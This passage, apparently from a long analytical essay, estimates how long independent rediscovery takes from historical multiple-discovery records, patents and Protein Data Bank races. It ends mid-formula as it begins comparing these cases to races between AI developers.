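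Potter counted an idea only if it could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent on a device like the transistor qualifies as a description, although he almost certainly could not have built one with the materials of the time. Potter tried to exclude people who had merely copied. Thomas Hancock, for example, apparently began work on vulcanizing rubber only after obtaining a sample of Charles Goodyear's and working out how it was made. Potter generally trusted historians who said that two inventors were independent, and he did not exclude people just because they may have known of other efforts. Some of the inventors he counted therefore probably knew of others' work.

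Potter did not calculate gaps, but several of his examples have dates. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959. Gustaf de Laval invented a steam turbine in 1882 and Charles Parsons a different type in 1884. For the transistor, 22 years passed between Lilienfeld's patent and the one Bell Labs filed in 1948, but that is the time from a description to a working device. The gap between two working devices could be much shorter or much longer.

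The gap for the light bulb depends on whether we count any working bulb or only practical ones. Ogburn and Thomas listed an incandescent light by Jobard and de Clangey in 1838 and another by Starr in 1846, a gap of eight years. Potter's example is Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, who both patented bulbs in 1880, a gap of zero. Inventors before Edison had often made bulbs that worked but were impractical.

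Potter's results also allow a rough estimate for important inventions in general. If the 72 inventions with two or more successes had gaps like those in Ogburn and Thomas's list, about 55 of them would have had a second success within ten years, or 29% of all 190. This estimate is crude, because Potter included near-successes and the two collections cover different things, but it is much lower than the 76% for recorded multiples alone.

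For less celebrated inventions, the chance of a second inventor appears to be far lower. Potter reports that Clancy tentatively put it at about 8% over the following decade. If that chance stayed constant, it would take about 83 years for half of all inventions to have a second independent inventor. Another study Clancy found, of patent disputes between 1998 and 2014, suggests a rate of only 0.02% a year.

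These estimates do not necessarily conflict with Potter's. He suspects that his rate is higher because important problems attract more inventors, and Clancy notes earlier research that suggests the same. The low rates also don't show that rivals would have needed decades to make the same invention, because most rivals could read about it and had no reason to reinvent it. A second inventor may have been a year away from succeeding in many of the 118 cases where Potter found no second success or near-success.

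## Allowing for the gaps that records cannot show

Recorded gaps are a poor guide to how long a second discoverer would have taken, mainly because most rivals give up once they hear of the first success. The people who compiled lists of multiple discoveries also had to stop at some date, preferred famous cases, and often knew only the year of a discovery.

### Which way each distortion pushes

In 2003 three teams of immunologists published the same finding about killer T cells, which destroy infected cells. These cells multiply at their second encounter with an infection only if another kind of T cell helped them at the first. According to Bikard (2013), in *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*, the first team submitted its paper on 3 December 2002, the second on 13 January 2003 and the third on 11 February. The first two submissions were 41 days apart,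 and the first and last were 70 days apart. The first paper came out on 20 February. If the third team had needed another month, it could have read the answer before finishing, and nobody could safely have called its work independent.

This loss of long gaps is called truncation. It can only shorten the average recorded gap, because a gap is recorded only if it is shorter than the disclosure delay. The very long gaps on record therefore come mostly from work that stayed secret or went unnoticed, like Mendel's, since a second person could not have remained unaware for decades of work that was disclosed and noticed.

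Censoring removes long gaps because the compiler stopped before the second discovery was made. Ogburn and Thomas published their list in 1922, so a discovery first made in 1900 could enter it only if someone repeated it within 22 years. Censoring shortens the average gap most for recent discoveries, so gaps in such a list would seem to shrink over time even if nothing had changed. A fair comparison between periods has to give every discovery the same number of years to be repeated and ignore later repeats.

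Relying on famous cases probably shortens the measured gaps too, because ties and quarrels make good stories and important problems attract more people. Clancy describes research on 1.4 million American patents which found that the more valuable ones, such as those whose owners kept paying to renew them, more often led examiners to reject a later application as not new. A few cases, such as Mendel's, are famous because the gap was so long. Anyone interested only in important discoveries should correct for the preference for good stories but not for the effect of importance.

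Matching inventions too loosely also makes the gaps look shorter. The economist Jacob Schmookler, whom Bikard quotes, complained in 1966 that Ogburn and Thomas had grouped different inventions under one name. He wrote that the electric telegraphs of Henry, Morse, Steinheil, and Cooke and Wheatstone were not the same telegraph. If he was right, each of these telegraphs was reinvented later than the list suggests, or never.

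Rounding dates to whole years makes individual short gaps wrong, though it doesn't bias the average. Two discoveries made three months apart have about a three in four chance of falling in the same calendar year, which is recorded as a gap of zero. Otherwise the gap is recorded as one year. The average over many such pairs is still three months, but every entry is wrong. Two discoveries made on random days of the same year are four months apart on average. More than a third of the gaps in the 1922 list are same-year ties, so the list is no use for telling a one-week lead from a six-month lead.

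### Working out what is missing

The constant-rate model shows how large the effect of truncation can be. Let $m$ now stand for the arrival rate instead of the median gap. The probability that the wait $T$ for a second discoverer lasts longer than $t$ years is

$$P(T>t)=e^{-mt},$$

and the mean wait is $1/m$. At a rate of 0.1 a year, the second discoverer arrives after ten years on average.

The rate depends on how many teams are trying. If $n$ equally good teams each have a rate $r$, the first success comes at a combined rate of $nr$. The winner then drops out, which leaves

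$$m=(n-1)r.$$

If three teams each succeed at a rate of 0.05 a year, the first success takes 6.7 years on average and the second takes another ten. With eleven such teams, the first takes 1.8 years and the second another two. With only two, the average gap is twenty years. The gap therefore depends on $m$, the number trying, which Merton complained that nobody knows.

Now suppose that the first team's result becomes known after a time $L$, and that all independent work on the problem then stops. A multiple appears in the record only if the second team arrives before $L$, which has the probability

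$$P(T\le L)=1-e^{-mL}.$$

The mean of the gaps that do appear is

$$E[T\mid T\le L]=\frac{1}{m}-\frac{L}{e^{mL}-1}.$$

The first term is the true mean wait, and the second is the amount that truncation subtracts from it. With $m=0.1$, the true mean wait is ten years. If the disclosure delay is ten years, 63% of discoveries become multiples, and their gaps average about 4.2 years. If the delay is two years, only 18% become multiples, and their gaps average about one year.

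The table adds a much faster field and a much slower one.

| True mean wait | Multiples if disclosure takes 2 years | Their mean gap | Multiples if disclosure takes 10 years | Their mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 86% | 0.7 years | Over 99% | 1.0 year |
| 10 years | 18% | 1.0 year | 63% | 4.2 years |
| 100 years | 2% | 1.0 year | 10% | 4.9 years |

If a discovery is disclosed after two years, the mean recorded gap is about one year whether rivals would have needed an average of ten years or a hundred to make it themselves. When second discoverers are rare, those who arrive before disclosure are spread almost evenly over that period, so their average gap is about half the delay, whatever the arrival rate. A short average gap in a field that publishes quickly is therefore very weak evidence that rivals were close behind.

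The share of discoveries that become multiples is much more useful, because it falls from 86% to 2% down the same column. Anyone who knows this share, $p$, and the disclosure delay, $L$, can calculate the rate, $m=-\ln(1-p)/L$. Potter found a second success or near-success for 38% of his inventions. That share implies a mean wait of about four years if rivals typically heard of an invention after two years, and about 21 years if they heard after ten. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the disclosure delay, which nobody has measured for those inventions.

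When the individual gaps are known, it is better to divide the number of second discoveries by the total number of years in which one could have happened. In the example of 100 discoveries with a ten-year delay, the gaps for the 63 multiples added up to about 265 years, and the 37 others went unmatched for ten years each, or 370 years in total. Dividing 63 by 635 gives 0.1 a year, the correct rate. Using the multiples alone would give more than twice that. Researchers can do this only if they have kept a record of the discoveries that nobody repeated and how long each stayed unmatched and undisclosed. Ogburn and Thomas did not, so nobody can correct their list this way.

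Real disclosure delays vary, but allowing for this does not change the result much. If news of the first discovery also arrives at a constant rate, after two years on average, 17% of discoveries become multiples and their gaps average 1.7 years instead of one.

A more serious problem is the assumption that every discovery has the same arrival rate, which the mixture of near-ties and very long gaps in the 1922 list makes doubtful. With the same two-year delay, 18% of discoveries would become multiples either if every discovery had a mean wait of ten years, or if 21% had a mean wait of one year and nobody was working on the rest. A leader could usually expect years alone with a discovery in the first case, whereas in the second, rivals were either close behind or absent.

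The spread of gaps inside the window helps distinguish these possibilities. About 52% of the recorded gaps would be shorter than a year under the first possibility, and 73% under the second. A researcher needs dates accurate to the month and a good number of cases to detect this difference.

### Clancy's estimate of the wait

Clancy made a related calculation from how often researchers are beaten to a result. In a 1966 survey of academics, Warren Hagstrom found that 1.2% had already been beaten to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5%. Clancy assumed that a project takes one year, so that the chance of someone else publishing the idea is 2–3% a year, and then asked what would happen if the researcher abandoned the idea.

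If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2% a year, the chance that nobody does within twenty years is $0.98^{20}$, or 67%. At 3% a year, it is $0.97^{20}$, or 54%. The mean wait would be about 50 years at 2% and 33 years at 3%. If a project takes two years instead of one, the same risk is spread over twice the time, and 74–82% of ideas are still unmatched after twenty years. For an important idea, Clancy considered a yearly chance of 10%, which leaves only 12% unmatched after twenty years.

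Clancy warns that the yearly chance of rediscovery may not be constant. It could rise as researchers fill in the knowledge around an idea, or fall as they move on to other subjects. Ideas also differ greatly in importance, and he concludes that the main lines of science have plenty of potential second discoverers while the details have few. He thinks the ideas most easily missed are those whose importance becomes clear only later, because few people were looking for them.

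The arithmetic also changes if some ideas are more likely to be rediscovered than others. Suppose that 5% of ideas have a 50% yearly chance of rediscovery and the other 95% have none. The average is 2.5%, as in Hagstrom's survey, but after twenty years about 95% of ideas are unmatched, compared with 60% if every idea had the average chance. Nearly all of the few popular ideas would be rediscovered within a few years. An average rate can therefore overstate the chance of rediscovery for most ideas and greatly understate it for the ones that people are racing to discover.

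Wars and political divisions give some direct evidence, because they lengthen the disclosure delay. In the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Clancy reports a study that compared the titles of the two sides' papers from those years. The titles should have stayed similar if scientists on both sides had been about to make the same discoveries, but they grew less alike each year until the war ended.

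During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians also developed different specialties. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent twenty years taking one problem to everyone in America who might be able to solve it, without success. When contact improved around 1990, he found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. These cases support the idea that some waits are very long and that disclosure normally hides them. They also show that separated groups may stop working on the same problems, in which case arrival rates from before the separation would no longer apply.

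### Protein structures

The most complete modern record of second discoverers comes from structural biology, the study of the 3D shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Most journals require researchers to deposit a finished structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before they will publish it. The archive keeps the structure hidden until publication, usually two to six months later, or for a year at most. It therefore holds a dated record of finished work, including work by teams that were beaten to a discovery and never published.

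Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these records to find 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017. Two teams were in a race if they had no members in common, their proteins were at least 50% similar in sequence, and the second team deposited its structure before the first team's structure became public. Hill and Stein treated the first team to release its structure as the winner. In their survey, 80% of structural biologists rarely or never circulate findings before journal publication, so most losers probably didn't know about the winner's result when they deposited.

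In one race, teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, both tried to determine the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein. Leiden collected its X-ray data on 3 February 2012, more than seven months before Irvine. But Irvine deposited its finished structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden. Irvine's structure became public on 19 June and Leiden's on 21 August, nine weeks later.

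In races of this kind, the loser's structure came out an average of 0.36 years (a little over four months) after the winner's. This gap between releases is limited because the loser had already finished when the winner's structure appeared, and the archive would release the loser's structure within a year of its deposit. The figure mostly reflects the time the loser's paper had left in review. Hill and Stein also excluded races in which the two structures came out within two weeks of each other, which raises the average.

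Even the order of finish is uncertain in such close races. The order of release matched the order of publication in 83% of the 99 races for which Hill and Stein (2024, *Online Appendix*) had both journal dates.

The archive also includes some of the teams that truncation normally removes. Most depositors report when they collected their X-ray data, so Hill and Stein could identify teams that had their data but no finished structure when a rival's result appeared. The part of their sample with usable dates had 1,778 such teams, against 979 that had already deposited. Nearly two thirds of these second teams therefore lost the chance to finish independently. The true proportion is higher, because teams that gave up without depositing anything are missing from the archive.

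Many of these teams may have been close. They had collected their data 1.6 years earlier on average, and scientists in this field typically deposit one to two years after collection. But they released their structures 2.13 years after the winner's, six times the delay in the other group. Hill and Stein found that they used the time to add more structures and to study what the protein does. They were also more likely to use a technique that builds a new structure from a similar known one, which the winner had just supplied. They therefore finished their work knowing the winner's result, and some partly copied it.

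Pooling the two groups gives an average gap of about 1.5 years. That is a poor estimate of how long the second team needed, because most of the teams in that average had changed their projects after learning the answer. A team that knows the leader's result may release its own later than an independent team would have, because matching the leader exactly is no longer worth much.

The rewards for coming second help to explain this. Losers received 21% fewer citations than winners overall. Those who released within a month of the winner lost no citations, but those about eight months behind received 50% fewer. Hill and Stein warn that lateness does not explain the whole trend, because teams partly choose how long to delay. Still, a researcher who expects to be far behind has a good reason to stop. Some may stop too readily because they overestimate the loss, since the average respondent in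 Hill and Stein's survey of 822 structural biologists expected a loser to get 59% fewer citations.

These records also allow a check on Clancy's yearly rate. Alongside Hagstrom's figure, he used the share of structures in the archive that lost a race, about 2.9%. But that is the chance of losing between deposit and release, a period of two to six months, so the yearly rate is several times higher. By the formula above, it is between about 0.06 and 0.18, which gives a mean wait of 6 to 17 years. At those rates, between 3% and 31% of structures would still be unmatched after twenty years, well below Clancy's 54–67%.

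This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Many deposits could not have been in a race because they are further versions of proteins that someone had already solved, so the rate for new structures may be even higher. But a few popular proteins may account for most of the races, in which case the wait for an ordinary protein could be much longer than 17 years. Clancy notes that the most popular group of similar proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group.

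### Papers that share the credit

Bikard used citations to look for multiples across science, mostly in biology and medicine. When two teams make the same discovery, other scientists tend to cite both papers in the same parenthesis. He searched the reference lists of about 42,000 articles in 15 leading journals for pairs of papers with no author in common. A pair qualified if more than half of the articles that cited either paper cited both, and if the two citations appeared side by side every time he could check. This left 720 pairs, which represent 578 discoveries.

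The two papers in a pair came out 1.8 months apart on average. In 373 pairs they appeared in the same month, and 267 of those pairs shared a journal issue. Editors often arrange for two such papers to appear together, so many of these ties are like the joint presentation of Darwin and Wallace. Without the same-issue pairs, the average rises to about 2.9 months.

Bikard considered only papers published in the same or neighboring calendar years, so no pair could be two years apart. This limit alone does not explain the short gaps. He reasoned that unrelated papers would be at least six months apart on average, and the real pairs were much closer than that.

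But his citation test probably removed many longer gaps. If the second paper has half as many citations as the first, at most half of the articles citing either one can cite both, so the pair fails the test. In Hill and Stein's races, losers about eight months late had, on average, half the winner's citations. If credit works similarly in the rest of biology, a typical pair eight months apart would not have qualified, even if neither team had known about the other.

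Bikard published a larger dataset, of 10,927 pairs, with *Idea twins* (2020). In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, he lists the number of months between publications as one of four measures of how similar two papers are. Selecting pairs by this measure is sensible for research that needs close matches, such as comparing what universities and companies do with the same discovery, but the average gap in those pairs will reflect the selection rule.

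The pairs are not all independent either. Bikard asked ten of the discoverers how they had made their discovery. Nine mentioned the other paper without prompting, and the tenth said angrily that his idea had been stolen. Other interviews also included accusations of theft. The 1.8-month average is best read as the typical gap between teams that scientists treated as equals, because teams that came in a year later are largely missing from the data.

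### What happened when patents became public sooner

If truncation works as the model supposes, earlier disclosure should reduce the number of duplicates. A change in American law allows a test of this. For applications filed from 29 November 2000, the patent office began publishing by default 18 months after filing, instead of waiting until it granted the patent. *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018) reports that this brought publication forward by about two years.

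Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, found that disclosing inventions earlier reduced duplicated claims by between 2.9% and 14.3%, which Clancy rounds to 5–15%. They measured duplication by counting how often examiners rejected part of a later application because an earlier patent already covered it or made it obvious. They compared patents filed just before and just after the change to earlier disclosure, compared American patents with European applications for the same inventions, and compared how groups changed over time.

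Records that start late can also miss cases. Lück and colleagues' American data begin in March 2008, so they omit many rejections from the first years after the change. The researchers therefore repeated the work with European records, which go back to 1977. Between patents filed just before the change and those filed just after, duplicated claims fell by roughly 10–13% in the American data and 5–10% in the European data.

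Duplicates fell, as the model predicts, but by less than it predicts. If independent work stopped on publication, cutting the delay from about three and a half years to one and a half should have removed more than half of them. The drop was smaller partly because the law did not shorten every delay, since inventors who sought protection only in the United States could still keep their applications secret until grant. Many inventors also do not search patents carefully, and learn of a rival's work some other way or not at all. In addition, many of the rejected claims came from applications filed years later, when the earlier patent would have been public under either rule. Some of those applicants had probably tried to adapt an invention they already knew about.

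The publication date is therefore a poor measure of $L$ for patents. It is a much better measure in structural biology, because teams working on a protein watch the archive closely.

Disclosure also changes what rivals do. Hegde and colleagues found that after the change, patents on very similar inventions overlapped less, while more distant but related patents overlapped more. Inventors apparently moved away from inventions that someone else had claimed and used the published ideas elsewhere. The records then show no date for a second discovery, even though the rival may have been close behind until the day of publication.

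Contact between rivals can also lead them to similar inventions at about the same time. *The determinants of parallel invention* (Kang and Bekkers, 2022) covers engineers from competing companies who met about every two months to develop mobile phone standards. Companies that received the same information about the technical problems to be solved were more likely to produce similar inventions afterwards. When the inventors had also met in person, the likelihood was up to about five times as high.

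The model assumes that each team works independently at its own steady rate. If a meeting sets several teams to work on the same problem on the same day, their results will bunch together, and the first gap will be short even if each team would rarely have thought of the problem alone. That short gap is real, so correcting it for truncation would wrongly lengthen it. But a gap produced this way applies only to rivals who keep getting the same information at the same time.

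## Testing whether faster communication shortened the gaps

If regular contact leads rivals to similar inventions at about the same time, as it did among mobile phone engineers, gaps should have shortened over the centuries as printed journals, better postal services and the telegraph brought scientists and inventors into closer contact. The gaps did shorten in the list that Ogburn reprinted in *Social Change*. The table divides the list's 129 usable cases by the year of the first discovery.

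| First discovery | Cases | Median gap | Same year | More than ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1700 | 27 | 9 years | 4 (15%) | 12 (44%) |
| 1700–99 | 26 | 3 years | 7 (27%) | 10 (38%) |
| 1800–49 | 45 | 1 year | 20 (44%) | 7 (16%) |
| 1850–1900 | 31 | 0 years | 17 (55%) | 2 (6%) |

Long gaps fell from 12 of 27 cases to 2 of 31. If the cases were a random sample, a drop this large would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. They are not a random sample, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

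The known errors in the list do not explain the change either. Correcting the three wrong gaps (Porta's cold mirror, the operation for aneurysms and Oken's skull) raises the share of gaps longer than ten years to 46% before 1700 and 44% in the eighteenth century. With these corrections, long gaps become rarer only from about 1800, decades before telegraph lines connected many cities. If faster communication caused the change, much of the effect must have come from journals and the post.

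The mix of subjects also changed. Mathematics, which has most of the longest gaps, accounts for 11 of the 27 earliest cases but one of the 31 latest. Without mathematics and astronomy, the median gaps in the four periods are 13, 3, 3 and 1 years, and the shares of gaps longer than ten years are 54%, 32%, 13% and 8%. The drop in mathematical cases therefore does not fully explain the decline.

### Four explanations

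Merton thought a discovery became virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools had accumulated and enough investigators had turned to the problem. On this view, gaps may have shrunk because new ideas and tools reached all the rivals sooner, so that they started at the same time, or because more people worked on each problem. In either case, second discoverers really did arrive sooner.

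Truncation and censoring could also each shorten the recorded gaps, even if rivals were no closer behind. Faster disclosure would have increased truncation, and censoring removes more long gaps from the later periods.

| Explanation | Real wait for a second discoverer | Share of discoveries that become multiples | Trend when every case has the same time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and tools spread sooner | Shorter | Higher | Remains |
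| More people work on each problem | Shorter | Higher | Remains |
| Disclosure stops rivals sooner | Unchanged | Lower | Remains, unless the limit is shorter than the disclosure delay |
| Rivals have had less time to repeat recent discoveries | Unchanged | Lower for recent discoveries | Disappears |

The share of discoveries that become multiples best distinguishes closer rivals from earlier disclosure. If the mean wait and the disclosure delay are both ten years, either cutting the delay to two years or making the arrival rate ten times higher shortens the mean recorded gap to about one year. But earlier disclosure lowers the share of multiples from 63% to 18%, while the higher arrival rate raises it to almost 100%.

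### Giving every discovery the same time

Censoring is the easiest explanation to test. The most recent first discovery in the list is from 1899, 23 years before Ogburn and Thomas published. The next table leaves out gaps longer than twenty years, so that every discovery has the same length of time for a repeat to be recorded.

| First discovery | Gaps of 20 years or less | Same year | Five years or less | More than ten years |
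|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1700 | 21 | 4 (19%) | 10 (48%) | 6 (29%) |
| 1700–99 | 20 | 7 (35%) | 14 (70%) | 4 (20%) |
| 1800–49 | 44 | 20 (45%) | 31 (70%) | 6 (14%) |
| 1850–1900 | 30 | 17 (57%) | 27 (90%) | 1 (3%) |

With a limit of ten years instead of twenty, the trend is weaker but doesn't disappear. The medians are then 4, 1, 0 and 0 years.

The discoveries of 1800–49 provide simpler evidence against censoring. Rivals had at least 73 years to repeat them before the list came out, but only one of the 45 gaps was longer than twenty years, compared with 12 of 53 before 1800. Censoring may have removed a few long gaps from the last decades of the list, but it cannot explain why they were already so rare in 1800–49.

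### Closer rivals or earlier news

Limiting the comparison to short gaps also gives a partial test of truncation. Suppose disclosure became faster but still always took at least five years, and nothing else changed. News would then never have prevented a gap of less than five years, so these gaps should look much the same in every period. Same-year ties made up 11 of the 24 gaps of five years or less (46%) before 1800, and 37 of 58 (64%) afterwards. This suggests that rivals got closer, but a difference of this size could easily be chance. Nineteenth-century journals could also spread news in much less than five years, in which case the test does not work.

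Potter found that the rate of parallel invention changed little between 1800 and 1970, which is limited evidence about whether faster communication shortened the gaps. Earlier disclosure should have lowered the rate, and closer or more numerous rivals should have raised it. These effects may have roughly cancelled out, or none of them may have been large. His survey also starts in 1800, so it misses the period with most of the long gaps.

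If more people were working on each problem, cases with three or more discoverers should also have become more common. In the 1922 list, about 44% of the cases from before 1700 have at least three dated discoverers, compared with about 19% for the eighteenth century and about 40% for each half of the nineteenth. The share did not rise steadily, but this is weak evidence against growing competition, because news that arrived sooner would have stopped many people before they became the third or fourth discoverer.

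*Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* attributes several simultaneous discoveries to an earlier result that the discoverers built on. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann set out a plan for proving the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and two mathematicians completed proofs in 1896. Yitang Zhang and James Maynard made separate advances on the gaps between primes in 2013, after a breakthrough by three other mathematicians in 2005.

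Starting at the same time would rarely be enough to make teams finish so close together. If equally good teams start together and each has a constant chance of success per year, the average gap between the first and second success is longer than the average wait for the first, because one fewer team is still trying. If the first proof took 37 years on average, the second would take at least another 37 on average, with less than a 3% chance of arriving within a year of the first. The teams' chances were probably not constant from 1859 onwards, and likely rose together as other people published further steps and tools.

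These examples are known because they were ties, so they can't show how often shared ideas lead to ties. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* also suggests that some new tools make ties less likely. When a method is very difficult, few people can use it at first, and they tend to coordinate their work. For example, Fiorini and Wilson made a conjecture about coloring graphs in 1977, and Fisk made the same one at about the same time. Tom Fowler proved it in his 1998 doctoral thesis. His supervisor was a leading expert in the difficult method the proof required, so a simultaneous second proof was very unlikely. Better communication between experts may therefore lead some of them to collaborate instead of making the same discovery independently.

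### Counting discoverers instead of years

In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner published two papers on the history of multiples, one of them subtitled "A test of communication theory". They proposed a model of how many people independently make each discovery. The simplest such model is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that one person's success has no effect on anyone else's. The probability of exactly $k$ discoverers is then

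$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!},$$

where $\mu$ is the average number of discoverers. If $\mu$ is 1, nobody makes 37% of the possible discoveries, one person makes another 37%, and two or more people make the remaining 26%.

Brannigan and Wanner argued that a "negative contagious" version fits better, in which each discovery makes another less likely, as you would expect if news of a success puts rivals off. In the standard form of the model, the rate of further discoveries after $k$ people have succeeded is $\alpha+\beta k$, and over a time $t$ the variance in the number of discoverers is $e^{\beta t}$ times the mean. A negative $\beta$ therefore makes the variance smaller than the mean. When $\beta$ is zero, the two are equal and the model is an ordinary Poisson distribution.

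The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton summarizes his 1986 reply to Brannigan and Wanner in *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his own work. He found that the mean and variance were nearly equal, so the contagious model predicted almost the same numbers as the simple one. The small remaining effect was positive in his own data, in Merton's, and in Ogburn and Thomas's. Each discovery seemed to make another slightly more likely, which is the opposite of what Brannigan and Wanner's theory requires. Simonton concluded that chance plays a much larger part than theories of inevitable discovery allow.

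This is a good objection to their model but not to the idea that news stops rivals, because some problems attract far more people than others, which can hide the effect of news. Suppose that half of all possible discoveries have an average of 1.6 discoverers and the other half have 0.4, and that news makes the variance 40% smaller than the mean in both groups. The combined mean is 1, but the variance is 0.96, because the difference between the groups adds variance. News would have a strong effect on every problem, yet the combined counts would still look almost exactly like a Poisson distribution.

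Later evidence also casts doubt on the simple Poisson model. Li and colleagues compared it with Merton's 264 multiples, 1,434 collected by Simonton, 880 from the Protein Data Bank and 624 from citation records. In all four collections, cases with many discoverers were more common than the model predicts. Large differences in how many people work on each problem would produce this pattern.

Counts of discoverers may be the wrong evidence for whether faster communication shortened the gaps. Simonton ran six simulations, adding complications such as news of successes and failures or differences in the chance of success. They all produced the same distribution of discoverers per multiple, and differed only in how many possible discoveries nobody made, which leave no record. In another 1986 paper, he reported that allowing for communication in the contagious model makes the discoveries nearly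 simultaneous. The model would therefore predict shorter gaps over time if news stopped more and more of the slower rivals.

### When scientists lost contact

The First World War and the Cold War suddenly reduced communication between scientists on opposing sides, so they can be used to test whether slower communication lengthened the gaps. If isolation only delayed news of discoveries, scientists on each side should have kept working on the same problems and unknowingly repeated each other's work, producing more multiples with longer gaps. If scientists need foreign ideas to stay on the same problems, isolation should have led the two sides to different work and produced fewer multiples.

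Evidence from the First World War suggests that scientists who were cut off from each other mainly moved to different topics. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger studied the war and the boycott of scientists from Germany and the other Central Powers that followed. Citations to enemy science fell by 85%, which shows how little research was getting through. According to Clancy, they compared topics by translating paper titles into English, reducing the words to their roots, and measuring how closely each title resembled the five most similar titles from various groups of countries. Before 1914, a paper typically resembled work from the opposing side about as closely as work from its own country. The two sides' topics drifted apart during the war. The drift stopped when journals began to arrive again, but the two sides did not fully return to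 the same topics.

Some of this change may have had nothing to do with lost contact, since governments at war direct scientists to military problems. Titles are also a rough guide to what scientists discovered. But Iaria and colleagues also compared scientists who had relied on recent foreign research with those who had relied on research from home. They found sharp declines in work worthy of a Nobel nomination from 1914 to 1926, when Allied scientists were cut off from their colleagues in the Central countries, and concluded that the loss of cooperation reduced the production of basic science and its use in new technology.

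These results support the idea that access to new knowledge speeds up discovery. A team that loses this access makes discoveries at a lower rate, so it should take longer to match a rival even if it stays on the same problem. But Iaria and colleagues measured topics and output, not the time between independent discoveries, so their results do not show how much the gaps lengthened.

The Cold War separation lasted much longer. Clancy draws on a 2012 study by George Borjas and Kirk Doran of what happened when American mathematicians gained access to Soviet work. From the 1930s, Andrei Kolmogorov developed important results in probability and trained a group of talented students at Moscow State University. One of them, Vladimir Arnold, solved a famous problem posed by David Hilbert and founded a new branch of geometry. Nobody played the same role in the United States, where mathematicians did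 far less work in these areas than their numbers would suggest.

Suppose Soviet mathematicians produced new ideas steadily over forty years of complete isolation, and Americans had a 2.5% yearly chance of matching each one. At the end, Americans would not have discovered 63% of the Soviet ideas. With the 10% yearly chance that Clancy considered for important ideas, the figure would be 23%. American citations to Soviet papers rose sharply after the Soviet collapse, so the Soviets evidently had useful results that Americans lacked. But the total number of papers and the citations to them changed little, and Clancy leaves open how much either side had missed. The isolation was also incomplete, which would have reduced the difference.

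### The same theorem in Toronto and Moscow

Some mathematicians in the East and West did work on the same problem. In 1971 Stephen Cook, at the University of Toronto, proved a theorem about satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. He showed that if a fast method exists for this problem, one also exists for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Leonid Levin, in Moscow, proved a roughly equivalent result. Wikipedia's *List of independent discoveries* dates Levin's proof to 1973 and says he didn't know of Cook's because communication between East and West was poor. It also reports that few people in the West knew of Levin's work until about 1978.

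By these dates, the gap was about two years, shorter than the 3-year median for the whole 1922 list. Isolation evidently did not prevent Levin from finishing soon after Cook. It probably helped keep the case a multiple, because with better contact Levin could have read Cook's proof before completing his own.

*Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* points out that Jack Edmonds, who was working in Waterloo, barely seventy miles from Cook, could have discovered the same result. Richard Karp, a recent colleague of Cook's at Berkeley, might have done so too. Neither is on record as an independent discoverer, and Karp instead built on Cook's theorem in 1972. They may have been closer than Levin to proving it, but they heard of Cook's proof early enough that a second one would have been pointless.

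The max-flow min-cut theorem, which gives the most that can pass through a network, also has a gap of two years. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson reported it in the United States in 1954, and Anton Kotzig proved a restricted version in Bratislava in 1956. Claude Shannon and his colleagues, also in the United States, published a proof in 1956 as well. It is unclear whether Shannon's group worked independently, but if it did, the Iron Curtain made no visible difference to the gap.

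Publication dates can also fall close together for reasons unrelated to the research. Takakazu Seki's work on the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in formulas for sums of powers, was published in Japan in 1712, and Jacob Bernoulli's was published in Switzerland in 1713. The two countries had very little scientific contact, and historians who examined the case concluded that the discoveries were independent. But both men were dead by then, so the one-year gap depends on when other people printed their work. A quarrel within the Bernoulli family may have delayed the Swiss publication, which could otherwise have come out before Seki's. Nobody can tell from these dates how far apart the discoveries were.

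Short gaps between isolated rivals are also easier to find than long ones. No American had solved Diaconis's problem by the time he took it to Soviet mathematicians. After that contact, the Americans could no longer solve it independently, so the case cannot appear in a list of multiples, however long they would have needed. The two-year gaps show that isolated groups can stay close when they work on the same problem, but they don't show how often this happens.

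## Choosing historical cases that resemble a race between AI developers

Cook and Levin proved the same theorem with almost no contact. AI developers, by contrast, follow each other's releases, hire each other's staff, and often learn that something is possible before they can do it themselves. They also need far more money than a mathematician does.

Faster chips could also help several AI developers reach the same result at about the same time, whether or not they learn from each other, as the telescope did for the discoverers of sunspots.

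### Three ways for a follower to succeed

A follower's discovery is independent if the follower knows nothing of the leader's success. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way for people to exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found the same method in the United States in 1977. The gap was about three and a half years, but it could have lasted more than twenty without disclosure cutting it short, because GCHQ kept Cocks's work secret until 1997.

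In an informed arrival, the follower knows that the leader succeeded but not how. Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, reports that 90–98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors. "Independent" here means only that they did not copy. Some of them must have known that the product existed, which makes their arrivals informed.

In a copied arrival, the follower may have stolen the leader's methods, read about them, hired someone who knew them, or worked them out from the product.

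These three routes produce very different gaps, even in the same race. Suppose that a follower's arrival rate is $m_0$ at first, $m_1$ once it hears of the leader's success after a time $a$, and $m_2$ once it learns the methods after a further time $b$. The average lag is then

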